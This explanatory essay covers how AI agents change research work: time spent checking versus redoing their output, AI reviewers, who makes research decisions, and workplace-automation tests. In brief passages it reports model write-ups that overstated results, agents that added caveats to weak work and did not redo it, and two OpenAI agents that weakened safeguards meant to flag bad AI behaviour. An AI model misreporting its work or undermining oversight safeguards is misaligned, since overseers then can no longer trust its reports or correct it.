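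| Agent's success rate | Hours checking | Hours redoing failures | Total per task | Growth in tasks needed to keep total hours level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.6 | 2.25 | 2.85 | 1.05 times |
| 46% | 0.6 | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.35 times |
| 79% | 0.6 | 0.63 | 1.23 | 2.4 times |
| 100% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 5 times |

As agents improve, checking their work grows from about a fifth of the human time spent on a task to all of it, so a worker would feel that her job had turned into checking. But the total human time per task falls by almost 80 percent, so checking keeps as many people employed only if the company wants about five times as much work done. If checking time is also halved, the company has to want about ten times as much.

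The calculation assumes that a checker always spots a failure, which is optimistic. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers eight cases in which OpenAI and academic partners used agents to update old scientific programs, and much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results. In research, checking work can take nearly as long as doing it. The write-ups by Epoch's models overstated the results, and the only sure way to catch this was to examine the experiments.

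In some fields, software can check results with little human effort. When OpenAI released a set of mathematical results in October 2026, it included formal versions of many proofs, which a computer can verify line by line. People still had to check the conventional manuscripts. The day after the release, the company withdrew three of them because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

AI can also review AI's work. Kirgis and colleagues let their agents send drafts to AI reviewers, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It found many of the faults the human experts later found, but it buried the serious ones among minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that verdict too much weight. Because both papers were bad, the test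 can't show whether a strict AI reviewer recognises good work or rejects everything. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests agents on open scientific problems, warns that a paper can seem sound even if nobody ran its experiments as described.

If AI reviewers become reliable, developers could use their judgments to train better research agents, so both checking and building would need fewer people. For now, companies have reasons to keep people involved. In October OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. EconoTimes reports that the time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, partly because of new hires and partly because existing staff moved to this work after a security incident in July.

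### Choosing, deciding and fitting in

People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, and in September high-level planning made up only a tiny share of agents' output. But that may be changing. When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, researchers credited people. For the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said agents had helped produce key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage would last. The Decoder reports that, by Anthropic's estimate, people there already make less than 10 percent of decisions about direction. That is hard to reconcile with an index in which Claude leads only a quarter of the work, unless most of those decisions are small ones made within a task.

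Even if people keep making the large decisions, those decisions may not provide work for many people. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, so one person's choices already keep several agents busy. Taking responsibility for the work may need even less time. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to put the repair into use. The engineer made only that one decision, though she would have needed to understand the pipeline to make it well.

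Fitting AI to an organisation seems harder for agents, because the facts they need are scattered among colleagues and files. The closest available test is *We tried to automate Epoch*, in which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own workplace, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models had to find the context themselves and meet the standard Epoch expects of its staff. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. An employer could not simply hand over work to models at that level, but the remaining problems might be quick to fix. One Epoch researcher's earlier attempt to automate his own job had failed on every task.

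Epoch's files are probably better organized than those of a hospital or a port. Forward-deployed engineers also have to persuade people to change how they work, which none of these tests measures. That need for persuasion is a good reason to expect their jobs to outlast prompt engineering, but a weaker reason to expect many of them, since each engineer could serve more clients with better agents.

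### From tasks to jobs

The 46 percent success rate covers only the tasks that researchers delegated, so it does not measure how much of the job AI can do. A job may depend on the hardest tenth of its tasks, and researchers may have kept those for themselves. OpenAI is also unusually well placed to use agents because it has expert staff and its own models. An insurance company using the same models would probably delegate less and spend more time correcting the results.

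The tests also go out of date quickly. By December, Kirgis and colleagues' main agents were several models behind the best ones on sale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Epoch AI's researchers tried to avoid judging AI on selected tasks by listing all the work of a leading AI company. They divided it into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from zero to five. The ratings are their own judgements. OpenAI has used the same list to classify what its agents do. But even a perfect list would leave out how much research a company wants. If agents took over fifty of the sixty tasks, a company might dismiss most of its researchers, or it might run ten times as many projects and hire more people for the other ten tasks.
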